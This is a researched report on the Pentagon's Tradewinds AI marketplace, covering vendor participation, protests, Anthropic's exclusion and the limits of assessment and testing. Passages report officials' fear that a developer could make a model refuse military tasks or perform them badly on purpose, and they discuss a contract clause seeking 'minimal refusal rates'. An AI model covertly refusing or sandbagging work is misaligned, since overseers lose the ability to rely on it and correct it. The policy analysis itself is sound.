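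A completed prototype gives the buyer firmer evidence than a pitch does, because some government office has at least worked with the product. The buyer should still check what the project covered. Follow-on production carries forward "the results of a successfully completed prototype project", so a contract for a very different use could exceed the authority for follow-on production. For instance, software that passed a trial on aircraft maintenance records has not completed a prototype project for choosing targets.

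### How a purchase works

Suppose an Air Force office has more drone footage than its analysts can watch. An official searches the library and finds the small firm with the sorting program, along with two competitors. The official can contact all three immediately, ask for demonstrations and find out whether each product has an authority to operate on the office's network. The CDAO encourages this early contact.

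The office chooses the small firm and asks Tradewinds for the firm's assessment file, which contains its submission and the panel's evaluation. The contracting officer needs both for the contract record. The office then writes down what it wants the software to do and discusses the details with the firm. They might agree on a one-year license for 40 analysts, with training and technical support.

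The contracting officer must then document why the price is fair and reasonable, but can rely on relatively simple evidence. The CDAO's sample memo for a software license bases this finding on the vendor's commercial catalog price. A careful buyer could also ask what other customers pay and get quotes from the two competitors.

The office and the firm also negotiate data rights, which determine how each side can use the software and related information. The Air Force may want permission to move the software to another contractor's computers, while the firm may want to use military footage to improve its product. These questions remain open after the video is approved and rated. The CDAO describes payment, intellectual property, data rights, schedule and price as "fully negotiable".

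The contracting officer then obtains any legal, budget and small-business reviews that local rules require. The firm must be registered in SAM.gov by this stage. After both sides sign, the office reports the award to ARI.

The CDAO's guide includes sample emails in which a buyer first writes to a vendor on January 10 and the vendor confirms the scope and price on January 18. Those eight days illustrate how quickly the two sides could agree. They don't include drafting the contract or getting approvals, and a security approval can take much longer.

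The guide is inconsistent about how widely buyers should look. In the main text, the CDAO tells offices not to rely on the Marketplace alone when they look for qualified small businesses. But the guide's sample market research memo, which a busy contracting officer may well copy, describes a search of the Marketplace and then states that "no further market research was necessary".

The office can decide not to buy at any point before signing. It might dislike the demonstration, run out of money or choose a competitor. The firm might also use the same video to sell to several offices. Tradewinds keeps a separate public list, *Awarded Solutions*, of products that have won contracts, though it leaves out classified awards.

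### What a rival can challenge

Rival companies have fewer chances to protest than in a tender, because the office issues no new solicitation they could object to and has no losing bids to explain. They may learn of the purchase only after the contract is signed, or not at all.

A rival's options depend partly on the type of contract. If the office used an ordinary procurement contract, the rival could ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to decide whether the office should have held a competition. A promising argument would be that the office bought something well beyond the product in the video, so the original assessment did not cover it. The rival would find it harder to argue that its own product was better, because the Marketplace was not meant to identify the best one.

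When a company protests an other transaction agreement, the GAO generally considers only whether the agency had the authority to use that type of agreement. It does not review the agency's choice between vendors as it would in an ordinary procurement. In 2018 the GAO still upheld a protest by the software company Oracle against an Army production agreement with the cloud-computing firm REAN Cloud, because the Army had not provided for follow-on production in the prototype agreement and REAN Cloud had not finished the prototype.

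Congress later made follow-on awards easier to defend. Since December 2022, an agency has been able to make one even if its original request for proposals did not mention the possibility. The original project must still be completed successfully, so a rival could make that part of Oracle's argument today.

Judges have disagreed about whether the Court of Federal Claims can hear protests over other transaction agreements. In 2019 the court refused to hear SpaceX's challenge to Air Force rocket development agreements because it did not consider them closely enough connected to a procurement. In 2022 it accepted jurisdiction over Hydraulics International's protest about Army prototypes that could lead to a production contract. A Marketplace prototype with a planned follow-on looks more like the Army case.

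A company must also show that it is entitled to sue. In August 2025 the full Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against Percipient.ai, which sells computer-vision software. The company had complained that a US intelligence agency failed to consider commercial products like its own. The court held that only an actual or prospective bidder could bring such a case, and Percipient.ai had not been able to bid on the contract.

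That ruling could be a serious obstacle for a company that never submitted a video. The government could argue that the company ignored an open call and so never became a bidder. The company could reply that it would have bid on this requirement if the office had published it. None of these rulings concerned the Marketplace, so they do not settle whether one assessment can support years of purchases by different offices.

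Under the December 2025 law, an existing contractor can also forfeit payments the Pentagon has withheld if it files a GAO protest with no reasonable legal or factual basis, according to Mondaq. This mainly discourages existing contractors from using weak protests to delay their replacement.

### Is "without a traditional tender" accurate?

Wired's description is accurate for the purchase itself, because the office that signs the contract does not have to hold a tender.

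Approved products come from a public solicitation, even though buying one requires no new tender. The Army's contracting command at Rock Island issued the original Marketplace call on October 31, 2022, and the CDAO has kept successive versions open. Companies answer that call before any office buys from them, and there is good legal support for treating the review as a form of competition. It is a weaker form than a tender, though, because nobody compares the vendors' prices or their ability to meet the buyer's particular need.

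Congress allows the Pentagon to skip competition when it places the large order for follow-on production.

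## What it means that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take part

A company can take part in Tradewinds without selling anything to the Pentagon. Wired named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the participants, which could mean any of five things about each of them:

1. It has an account. Any vendor can create one, and nobody assesses its product at that point.
2. It has submitted a video, which the panel may have rejected.
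3. It has an awardable product, so government buyers can find its video in the library.
4. It has won a contract through that listing.
5. Military staff use its product, perhaps under a contract that has nothing to do with Tradewinds.

A firm that has only answered a solicitation on the wider Tradewinds portal, without making a video, could also reasonably count as a participant.

Only government users can search the library, so outsiders mostly learn about approvals from vendors. In June 2026 the contractor CACI publicized its AI platform's rating (Bennet, 2026, *CACI Agile AI Platform Earns Tradewinds 'Awardable' Status*). A month later, the warship builder HII did the same for two products that help forces control the radio spectrum (Edwards, 2026, *HII GRIMM, VIPER Earn CDAO Tradewinds 'Awardable' Status*).

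OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have made such an announcement. This is only weak evidence that they have no awardable products, because a company with a famous chatbot has less to gain from advertising the rating. Much more is public about their other dealings with the Pentagon.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awardable product in the Marketplace | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
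| Contract won through the Marketplace | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Prototype agreement of July 2025 | Up to $200 million | Up to $200 million | Up to $200 million |
| Classified-network agreement announced in May 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, by the end of August 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | None announced |

### The July 2025 agreements

On July 14, 2025, the CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon can spend up to $200 million under each award, but the companies may have earned less. The CDAO wanted them to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out a series of steps toward a goal with limited human direction.

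The CDAO gave few details of the work. The Intercept published more in September 2026 in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents. The news site obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government blacked out many passages before releasing them.

The four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on how their models perform and join tabletop exercises, in which participants work through a simulated crisis. Google was to report on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on responsible AI. In return, the Pentagon could give the companies test data and briefings on its missions, the threats it faces and its plans for adopting AI.

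Submitting a video to the Marketplace does not provide this kind of access, which Evangelista said companies most often complained of lacking.

The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessments would serve the public better. But the companies know more than anyone else about their unreleased models, so their forecasts could still be useful if the Pentagon does not rely on them alone.

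### Did the agreements come through Tradewinds?

Neither the CDAO's announcement of the awards nor The Intercept's account of the contract papers mentioned Tradewinds. The CDAO said that it had used its "organic acquisition authority", meaning its own power to award contracts. The awards could still have come through Tradewinds, since the CDAO sponsors the program and prototype agreements are one of the routes open to Marketplace buyers.

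A connection is still possible, because the CDAO could use the same authority to buy from the Marketplace or to run a solicitation through the Tradewinds portal. The contract files should show which solicitation, if any, led to each agreement. Unless that information is released, it would be a mistake to count the four ceilings, which total $800 million, as Tradewinds sales.

Military offices could also get the same companies' models in other ways. The CDAO said in July 2025 that it was already offering several generative AI models through an Army workspace that runs on software from the company Ask Sage, and inside data platforms such as Maven Smart System. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles shared purchasing for the federal government, said it added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule in August 2025. Agencies can order from that catalog on terms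 GSA has already negotiated.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

Language models sometimes refuse requests, often because their developers have trained them to avoid certain kinds of harm. These refusals can hinder legitimate military work. For example, an analyst may need to translate a captured bomb-making manual, and a model built for the general public might refuse to help. But a model that rarely refuses would also be easier to use for purposes its developer opposes.

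Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that one of the released documents, a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003, called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI denied ever agreeing to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an early draft from the Pentagon. He said OpenAI rejected the wording and the Pentagon agreed to remove it before the two sides signed.

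Biddle gave several reasons for doubt. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of the files it received is marked as a draft. OpenAI also appears to accept the contents of P00003 in a separate paper dated February 6, 2026, and signed by both sides. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon also confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon aide, suggested that there might be "wires crossing" between the released files and the real contract.

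The February 6 paper is not conclusive, because an early draft and the final text could both have carried the number P00003. The Pentagon could settle the dispute by releasing the final text. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for the clause.

The request also fits earlier reporting by Axios. According to *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (February 2026), OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards under their agreements for the military's unclassified systems.

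### Classified networks and GenAI.mil

At that time, Claude was the only one of the four companies' models available on classified systems, according to Axios. It became available there through a partnership with Palantir, which already had approval for classified work. The Pentagon separately used Anthropic's technology under the $200 million agreement to analyze imagery and other intelligence, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

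OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". The Intercept found that in the amended contract, OpenAI agreed to place its engineers alongside military staff, including at the commands that direct operations. The government blacked out an entire section headed "System Oversight". The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those two companies' classified-network contracts, so the difference is weak evidence of which companies were more cautious.

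On May 1 the Pentagon announced a wider set of agreements for classified networks. NTD's *Pentagon Forges Partnership With Leading AI Companies* (2026) puts the number of companies at seven but lists eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The networks handle information up to the secret level, according to the German broadcaster DW.

Most Pentagon staff are more likely to use these companies' models on GenAI.mil, the department's main AI platform, than through Tradewinds. More than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil in its first five months, according to Pentagon figures reported by DW, though that total doesn't measure how often they returned. Google's Gemini was on the platform first. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials announced the addition of ChatGPT and Grok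 on August 31, 2026.

OpenAI and Google therefore both have products in use at the Pentagon, whether or not either company has ever sent Tradewinds a video.

### Why the Pentagon barred Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these details and the following timeline from the court opinion in one of Anthropic's later lawsuits.

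In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

President Trump and Hegseth then accused Anthropic of endangering national security and announced that it was a supply chain risk. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, so some accounts date the designation to March instead of February. On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

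The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Officials told Axios that arguing with Anthropic over individual uses was unworkable. Relations had already worsened after the military used Claude in the raid to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon claimed that an Anthropic executive raised concerns about the operation afterwards, but Anthropic denied this.

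Officials also worried about Anthropic's technical control over Claude. A company that objects to a use could, in principle, change its model to refuse the task or perform it badly. This would be a serious problem for a commander who depended on the software.

Anthropic objected to what the military might do with Claude under terms that allowed every lawful use. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that Amodei refused to back down over concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. A contractual ban would keep those uses off limits even where the law allowed them.

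Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the companies' earlier contracts cast some doubt on such limits. Anthropic, like the other three, agreed in 2025 to help refine AI for areas that included "autonomous systems". But that phrase covers much more than weapons. An autonomous supply truck, for example, would not break Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare.

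OpenAI's deal makes the dispute harder to understand. Evans told The Intercept that OpenAI's signed agreement prohibits mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, limits that sound very similar to Anthropic's. The difference may lie in the wording, or in who decides whether a use breaks the rules, but the government has blacked out too much of the contract for outsiders to tell.

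The Pentagon could have let Anthropic's contract end and bought from someone else, which would have been an ordinary commercial decision. The supply chain designation goes further because it also keeps Claude out of the work contractors do for the department. The best defense of the designation is that Claude had reached classified systems through Palantir, so ending Anthropic's own contract might not have removed Claude.

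### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different legal powers.

In August 2026 a federal judge in Northern California ruled for Anthropic. She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that its designation as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" for criticizing the Pentagon's views on how to use AI, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

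On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case concerning the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work, Huamani reported. The Pentagon can therefore continue removing Claude from its systems and keep it out of defense work, despite the ruling in California.

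The decision worried other suppliers. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the judges for relying on a dictionary in key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words suggest lawmakers had different threats in mind.

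On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. The court appears not to have decided by early December 2026, so the September ruling stands for now.

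The removal took months. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban. In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a report that the Pentagon was using Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws.

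The 180 days ran out on September 2. About a week later, the Pentagon's technology chief said that 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

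### What a listing is worth to a barred company

If Anthropic does have an awardable product, the rating is of little use while the exclusion lasts. It establishes only that the Pentagon has met its legal duty to hold a competition. It does not allow an office to use a product that the department has ordered off its systems. An Air Force official could find a Claude video in the library and be able to justify buying the software without a tender, but still be unable to deploy it.

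The rating would become useful again if the full court overturned the exclusion or the Pentagon lifted it. Anthropic's product could still count as "post-competition", so an office could start negotiating without waiting for another monthly review. The disagreement over "any lawful use" terms would remain, and the company would need to decide whether to accept them.

The exclusion could cause more trouble for small vendors that build their products on Claude. Suppose the firm with the drone-footage program uses Claude to write a summary of each flight. Its awardable rating would not exempt it, because the exclusion also covers contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon systems. The firm would have to switch to another model before a military office could use the program.

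### Large companies in a program for newcomers

Tradewinds officials have promoted the Marketplace mainly to start-ups and small businesses, but contractors as large as HII and CACI also have products in it. Big technology companies use similar programs. Amazon Web Services announced in *Amazon Marketplace assessed ‘Awardable’ for DoD work in the P1 Solutions Marketplace* that its online software store had earned the same "Awardable" rating from Platform One, another military program that uses five-minute videos.

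OpenAI and Google have little need for this kind of help. They already have direct agreements with the Pentagon, a place on its main AI platform and names that buyers recognize. The library has unlimited space, but a start-up that appears beside them in a search could easily lose the buyer's attention.

The Pentagon also has reason to worry about depending on a few large suppliers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) describes the "Last Supper", a 1993 Pentagon dinner for about two dozen executives from leading defense contractors. A wave of mergers followed, and accounts of how the Pentagon lost its spirit of innovation often start with that dinner.

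Keeping the large AI companies out of the Marketplace would probably not help start-ups much, because GenAI.mil is a bigger threat to some of them. An office whose staff can already use Gemini and ChatGPT has little reason to buy a general writing assistant from a small firm, wherever that firm advertises it. A start-up with a specialized product, such as software that predicts engine faults, competes less directly with a chatbot.

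Some small companies also depend on the large ones. Ask Sage and similar firms sell the government secure ways to use other companies' models. Ask Sage's founder, Nicolas Chaillan, told Fortune (2026) that this was "probably a $2 billion market", though he has an interest in a high estimate.

There are good reasons to let the large companies in. Buyers can better judge whether a start-up offers anything extra when they can compare its product with OpenAI's or Google's. An office that wants 40 licenses for a particular task may also find it simpler to buy them directly than to pay an intermediary or wait for a department-wide deal. Anthropic's removal also shows the risk of having only one supplier, because the Pentagon had no other company's model ready on its classified systems when the dispute began.

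The large AI companies are also fairly new to military work. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024. A company like this may count as a "nontraditional defense contractor", so an office that wants to support small newcomers should check the company size on the submission form rather than rely on that label.

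## What the assessment shows about an AI product, and what it leaves untested

An awardable rating shows that a vendor described its product well enough to convince a panel and a government official. The panel does not run the product, so the rating is not evidence that it works. The rating also does not give a military office permission to use the product for any particular job.

The word "vetted" can suggest all of these things. Tradewinds' *Your Marketplace for AI/ML, Digital and Data Analytics Solutions* describes the videos as "assessed and vetted through competitive procedures", which is a claim about procurement law. Vendors can make the rating sound like more. CANA's *tradewinds solutions marketplace guide* says the company's planning tool ENTOURAGE "has met rigorous evaluation standards and is ready for rapid acquisition". An office can buy the tool quickly, but a reader could easily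 take "rigorous evaluation standards" to mean that somebody has tested it.

A credible description of the small firm's drone-footage program would explain how the program recognizes vehicles and cite figures for its accuracy. In a real test, someone independent of the firm would run it on military footage and count the vehicles it missed. Officials would then decide whether a particular office could use it to sort footage on a particular network. The office should test the program again before using it to pick strike targets, because mistaking a school bus for a missile launcher is much more serious than missing a truck in an archive.

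### What the panel can learn from a video

Under version 9.4 of the rules, the CDAO has assessors judge "technical merit" and decide whether products are "viable solutions". A "good" grade for the solution requires a credible scientific or technical basis, relevant and cited data, and a reasonable plan for managing technical risks. These requirements should keep out a fair number of products with impossible claims, such as software that claims to read license plates in satellite images too coarse to show them.

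None of the four criteria requires a measured error rate, although a vendor can cite one. The criteria also don't cover whether the intended use is legal, how the product handles personal data or who could get hurt when it fails. The rubric lists "technical risks" alongside the hardware, software and services a product needs, so a vendor could address them thoroughly without mentioning harm to people.

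The technology readiness level on the submission form is the closest thing to a record of testing. Level 6 means that a prototype has been tested in a relevant environment, and level 8 means that the finished system has been shown to work under expected conditions. Vendors choose their own level, though, and the panel doesn't grade it or the security status they report. Marketplace staff check the form for accuracy, but the CDAO does not mention any test report they could check the level against.

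The demonstration that vendors must show at level 6 or above is useful evidence that the product exists, but weak evidence of reliability.

A program that leaves an important detail out of one intelligence report in ten would have a 59 percent chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of making no mistakes on five randomly chosen reports. Because the vendor picks the reports for its demonstration, a flawless result is even more likely. To be 95 percent confident that a program fails on fewer than 1 percent of reports, a tester would need to run it on about 300 random reports without a failure.

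A vendor could also film an honest demonstration on a sunny day that doesn't show the buyer how well its program works in snow. In 2024, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, the algorithms in Maven, a Pentagon system that analyzes imagery, reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60 percent of the time in good weather but only 30 percent in snow.

### The checks that come later

An office that signs a contract may still need several approvals before its staff can use the product. Each check covers something different.

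| Check | Who decides | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awardable rating | Government Selecting Official, advised by the panel | The technical merit of the pitch | Whether the product works |
| Authority to operate | The official responsible for a system's security risk | Whether that risk is acceptable | Wrong or misleading output |
| Cloud security approval | Federal and Pentagon cloud authorities | How sensitive the hosted data may be | Whether the software is any good |
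| Test and evaluation | The buying office or a military test organization | Performance in the tested conditions | Failures in other conditions |
| Directive 3000.09 review | Senior Pentagon officials | Whether an autonomous weapon may go ahead | Software that only advises people |

To get an authority to operate, the office and the vendor work out how much damage a security breach could cause and choose protections to match, such as encryption and limits on who can log in. An assessor checks these protections, and an official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Offices can often reuse security evidence from elsewhere in the Pentagon, but approval for one network does not automatically cover another.

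In September 2025 the Pentagon announced that it would replace its existing process with the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which relies more on automation and continuous monitoring. Faster approval would help small vendors, who can wait a long time for permission to run software that an office has already bought. Approval still wouldn't establish whether the software gives correct answers, because a chatbot that invents travel regulations can hold a valid authority to operate if its data is secure.

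Products that run on a commercial cloud service also need cloud approval. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets a common baseline for civilian agencies and the military, and in 2025 it began testing a faster, more automated route to approval. The Pentagon adds its own "impact levels". Level 2 covers public and other less sensitive information, levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, and level 6 covers information classified up to secret. An office could not put soldiers' medical records into a product approved only for level 2, even if the product worked well.

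Test and evaluation is the stage when the Pentagon can find out whether a product does its job. Developmental tests check a system against its specifications, and operational tests check it under realistic mission conditions. An office buying a small software license has considerable freedom to decide how much testing to do. Under a prototype agreement, the trial can also serve as a test if the office sets a measurable standard beforehand.

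Buyers can use the Marketplace to find help with testing. One of its categories includes "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system fail. Tradewinds' list of contract winners includes two products from MORSE Corp, one for modernizing test and evaluation and another called Tulip, short for "Testing Users for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Performance".

### A smaller test office and a faster timetable

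Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. The military services run the tests. The office approves the test plans, examines the results and reports to the defense secretary and Congress.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and to end its contractor support. He cited an internal review that found redundant and nonessential work, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

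Toh and Ayoub wrote in the Brennan Center's March 2026 report that the Pentagon had "sharply curtailed" its testing of major weapons systems and had cut back its work on assessing risks to civilians. They argued that both changes make it harder to ensure that systems using AI will work as promised without excessive harm.

The cuts to the test office probably have little direct effect on Marketplace purchases. The office focuses on major programs, so it would not normally have examined a $400,000 software license even before the cuts. The cuts matter more when a small purchase grows. If the Army used follow-on production to turn a six-month trial at one base into a program for every unit, or built the software into a major weapon, it would have fewer independent experts to check the results.

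Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 also puts pressure on the later checks. He wants the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He listed security authorizations, testing and certification among the obstacles to remove, and let officials waive requirements not set by statute. He argued that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, which may not reliably do what its users intend.

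Some of these waivers could be sensible, because a second office gains little by repeating the security paperwork for the same product on a similar network. The 30-day target is harder to reconcile with careful testing. In a month, testers can run a prepared set of questions through a new model and compare its answers with the old one's, but they cannot find out whether staff stop checking the answers after using the model for six months.

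### A paperwork assistant and a targeting tool

The Marketplace holds very different products. In June 2026, Edgewater Federal Solutions earned an awardable rating for a tool that digitizes and manages government records (Petersen, 2026, *EdgeScanAI Achieves 'Awardable' Status on Tradewinds*). The Marketplace also includes what Edwards called HII's "spectrum dominance" products.

The CDAO's categories range from "streamlining business processes", which covers software that saves time on repetitive tasks, to "enhancing lethality", which covers products that make weapons, units or people more lethal. The same rubric applies to every category, so a more dangerous product faces no additional questions.

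Suppose one vendor pitches an assistant that processes travel claims and another pitches a tool that picks out enemy vehicles in drone footage. Both explain their products well and earn "good" on all four subjects. Each product makes a mistake 2 percent of the time, but neither panel could measure that error rate.

At a 2% error rate, an office that processes 10,000 travel claims a month would get 200 wrong. Staff would lose time and some people would be paid late, but they could complain and a clerk could correct the payment. If a unit used a targeting tool with the same error rate to flag 500 vehicles, 10 would be flagged wrongly, and some of those might be carrying civilians.

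A person would normally check each vehicle before a strike. If the software made ten mistakes, reviewers who caught nine would let one through, but reviewers who had come to trust the software and caught only half would let five through. Toh and Ayoub warn that commanders and operators may become too willing to accept an algorithm's recommendations. A useful test would therefore measure the people and the software together.

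The category names are an imperfect guide to risk. An assistant that sorts disability claims could seriously harm an injured soldier, even though it only handles paperwork. None of the contracts on the Tradewinds list in May 2026 came under "enhancing lethality". Even Palantir's AI Mission Command Platform, which sounds much closer to combat than a travel assistant, appeared under "improving situational awareness and decision-making".

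### When the autonomous weapons rules apply

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

The 2023 version requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials, including the Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. Some defensive systems, such as those that intercept incoming missiles under human supervision, are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

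Whether the targeting tool would need this review depends on what it does:

- **It highlights vehicles for a person to examine.** The tool advises a human, so it is not an autonomous weapon and does not need the senior review.
- **It guides a missile to a vehicle that an operator has chosen.** The weapon is semi-autonomous. The directive's design and testing standards apply, but it generally does not need the senior review.
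- **It chooses a vehicle and attacks without further human action.** The weapon is autonomous and needs the senior review unless an exemption or waiver applies.

The first version would be the easiest to sell as ordinary software, but it could still contribute to a deadly mistake. Other protections apply, including the laws of war and an operation's rules of engagement. But a buyer can't assume that a separate review will catch a bad targeting tool just because it is dangerous.

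The directive is also a department policy, so a defense secretary can change it without a vote in Congress, although the department must notify Congress of changes. Toh and Ayoub thought the Trump administration might weaken the AI rules introduced under President Biden, which they already considered inadequate.

### What happened with Rhombus Power's pitch

Rhombus Power, a company in Palo Alto, California, sells AI to the military and says the AI can predict attacks and other security events. On October 29, 2026, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, published the reporter Kyle Rempfer's investigation of the company, *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*.

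Rhombus said its platform had predicted North Korean missile launches, Iranian attacks and clashes on the China-India border, often weeks ahead. Its chief executive, Anshu Roy, said the platform had forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine "months in advance almost to the day". In a letter to Ukraine's defense minister, he wrote that the forecast had been accurate to within 12 hours.

Rhombus had influential supporters. Michèle Flournoy, a former Obama administration official who advised the company, said in 2023 that it was helping to warn US authorities about movements of nuclear weapons that had often escaped detection. Retired generals and political insiders introduced Roy to potential customers and praised his products. Rhombus also worked with WestExec Advisors, a consultancy Flournoy co-founded.

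The Project On Government Oversight reviewed records, including emails and military assessments, and drew on accounts from former employees and government officials. Together, these sources indicated that Rhombus often failed to deliver what it had advertised.

Military officials repeatedly warned Rhombus staff, including Roy, to stop going around official contracting channels. Staff at one or more military commands believed the company was using its relationships with senior leaders to cover up product failures. In one email, Roy asked Flournoy for help getting "fully funded" by Special Operations Command and suggested she speak to its commander. Critics call WestExec's kind of work "shadow lobbying".

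A former Rhombus vice president sued the company in the summer of 2026, accusing it of failing to report foreign contacts and of mishandling classified information to "falsely inflate" the abilities of products it sold overseas. A Rhombus spokesperson told Project On Government Oversight that an outside law firm had investigated and found no evidence to corroborate the allegations. The allegations are unproven and separate from the military assessments of how well the products worked.

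Rhombus does not appear to have won this business through Tradewinds. Its Air Force agreement dates from September 2020, before Tradewinds began. Federal Compass' *Air Force Award*, an entry in a contract database, lists $146 million that the Air Force had committed under that agreement, out of a possible $200 million. In September 2025, Rhombus signed another contract worth up to $200 million, but the company was not on the Tradewinds list of contract winners in May 2026. That list leaves out classified awards, and a company can submit a video without winning anything. The case is therefore evidence about military AI pitches in general, not about a failure of the Marketplace.

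It is difficult to judge a claim about prediction from a presentation. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump's Defense Department* describes a Rhombus booth where visitors could put on virtual-reality headsets and watch slideshows of case studies about the company's predictive abilities. A company can pick case studies in which its forecasts came true and leave out the rest.

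Even a high overall success rate would mean little without details of the predictions. Suppose a program predicts each day whether a clash will occur at each of several border posts, and clashes occur in 2 percent of cases. A program that always predicted "no clash" would be right 98 percent of the time but would never warn anyone. To judge Rhombus's claims, a tester would need the full list of forecasts, recorded before the events and including warnings about attacks that never came, and would need to compare them with a simple guess.

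A Marketplace panel might have judged Rhombus better than some of its customers did. An academic assessor could have noticed the missing comparison, and an introduction from a retired general earns no points under the rubric. But evidence of customers does earn points, and Rhombus had large government contracts to mention. It could also have said that its best results were classified, and the panel could not have asked to see them in the video.

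### The case for a light first check

The CDAO describes the Marketplace as part of a path that runs from an idea through research, prototyping, test and evaluation, and production to use. On this view, the panel only needs to find products worth a closer look, because testing comes later.

There are good practical reasons for this order. Imagine that the library holds 500 products, offices buy 40, and a thorough test costs $200,000. Testing all 500 would cost $100 million, while testing only the 40 would cost $8 million. Early tests would also be less useful, since nobody would yet know where the military planned to use each product. A test of transcription software in a quiet office, for example, would not show how well it works in a ship's engine room.

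If vendors had to pay for the tests, many small ones would stay away. Hegseth has called the purchase of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow", and Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, blames excessive regulation and bureaucracy for weakening US deterrence against China. Sankar's company profits when the Pentagon buys more software, but delay does harm the military if a useful product arrives after the troops needed it.

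Toh and Ayoub accept that the military needs to balance speed and caution, but they object that many claims about military AI "remain untested" while the Pentagon rushes to adopt it. They point out that the autonomous drones US start-ups sent to Ukraine were prone to errors, hard to repair and easily defeated by fairly basic jamming. They also question whether the Pentagon can get enough data about companies' proprietary systems to monitor them properly, and note that industry leaders increasingly influence the rules for testing their own products.

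The light first check is reasonable as long as the later checks happen. The argument for it weakens each time officials cut or waive those checks, and the Pentagon has been moving in that direction since 2025. The argument also fails if a busy office sees "awardable" and assumes somebody else has already done the testing.

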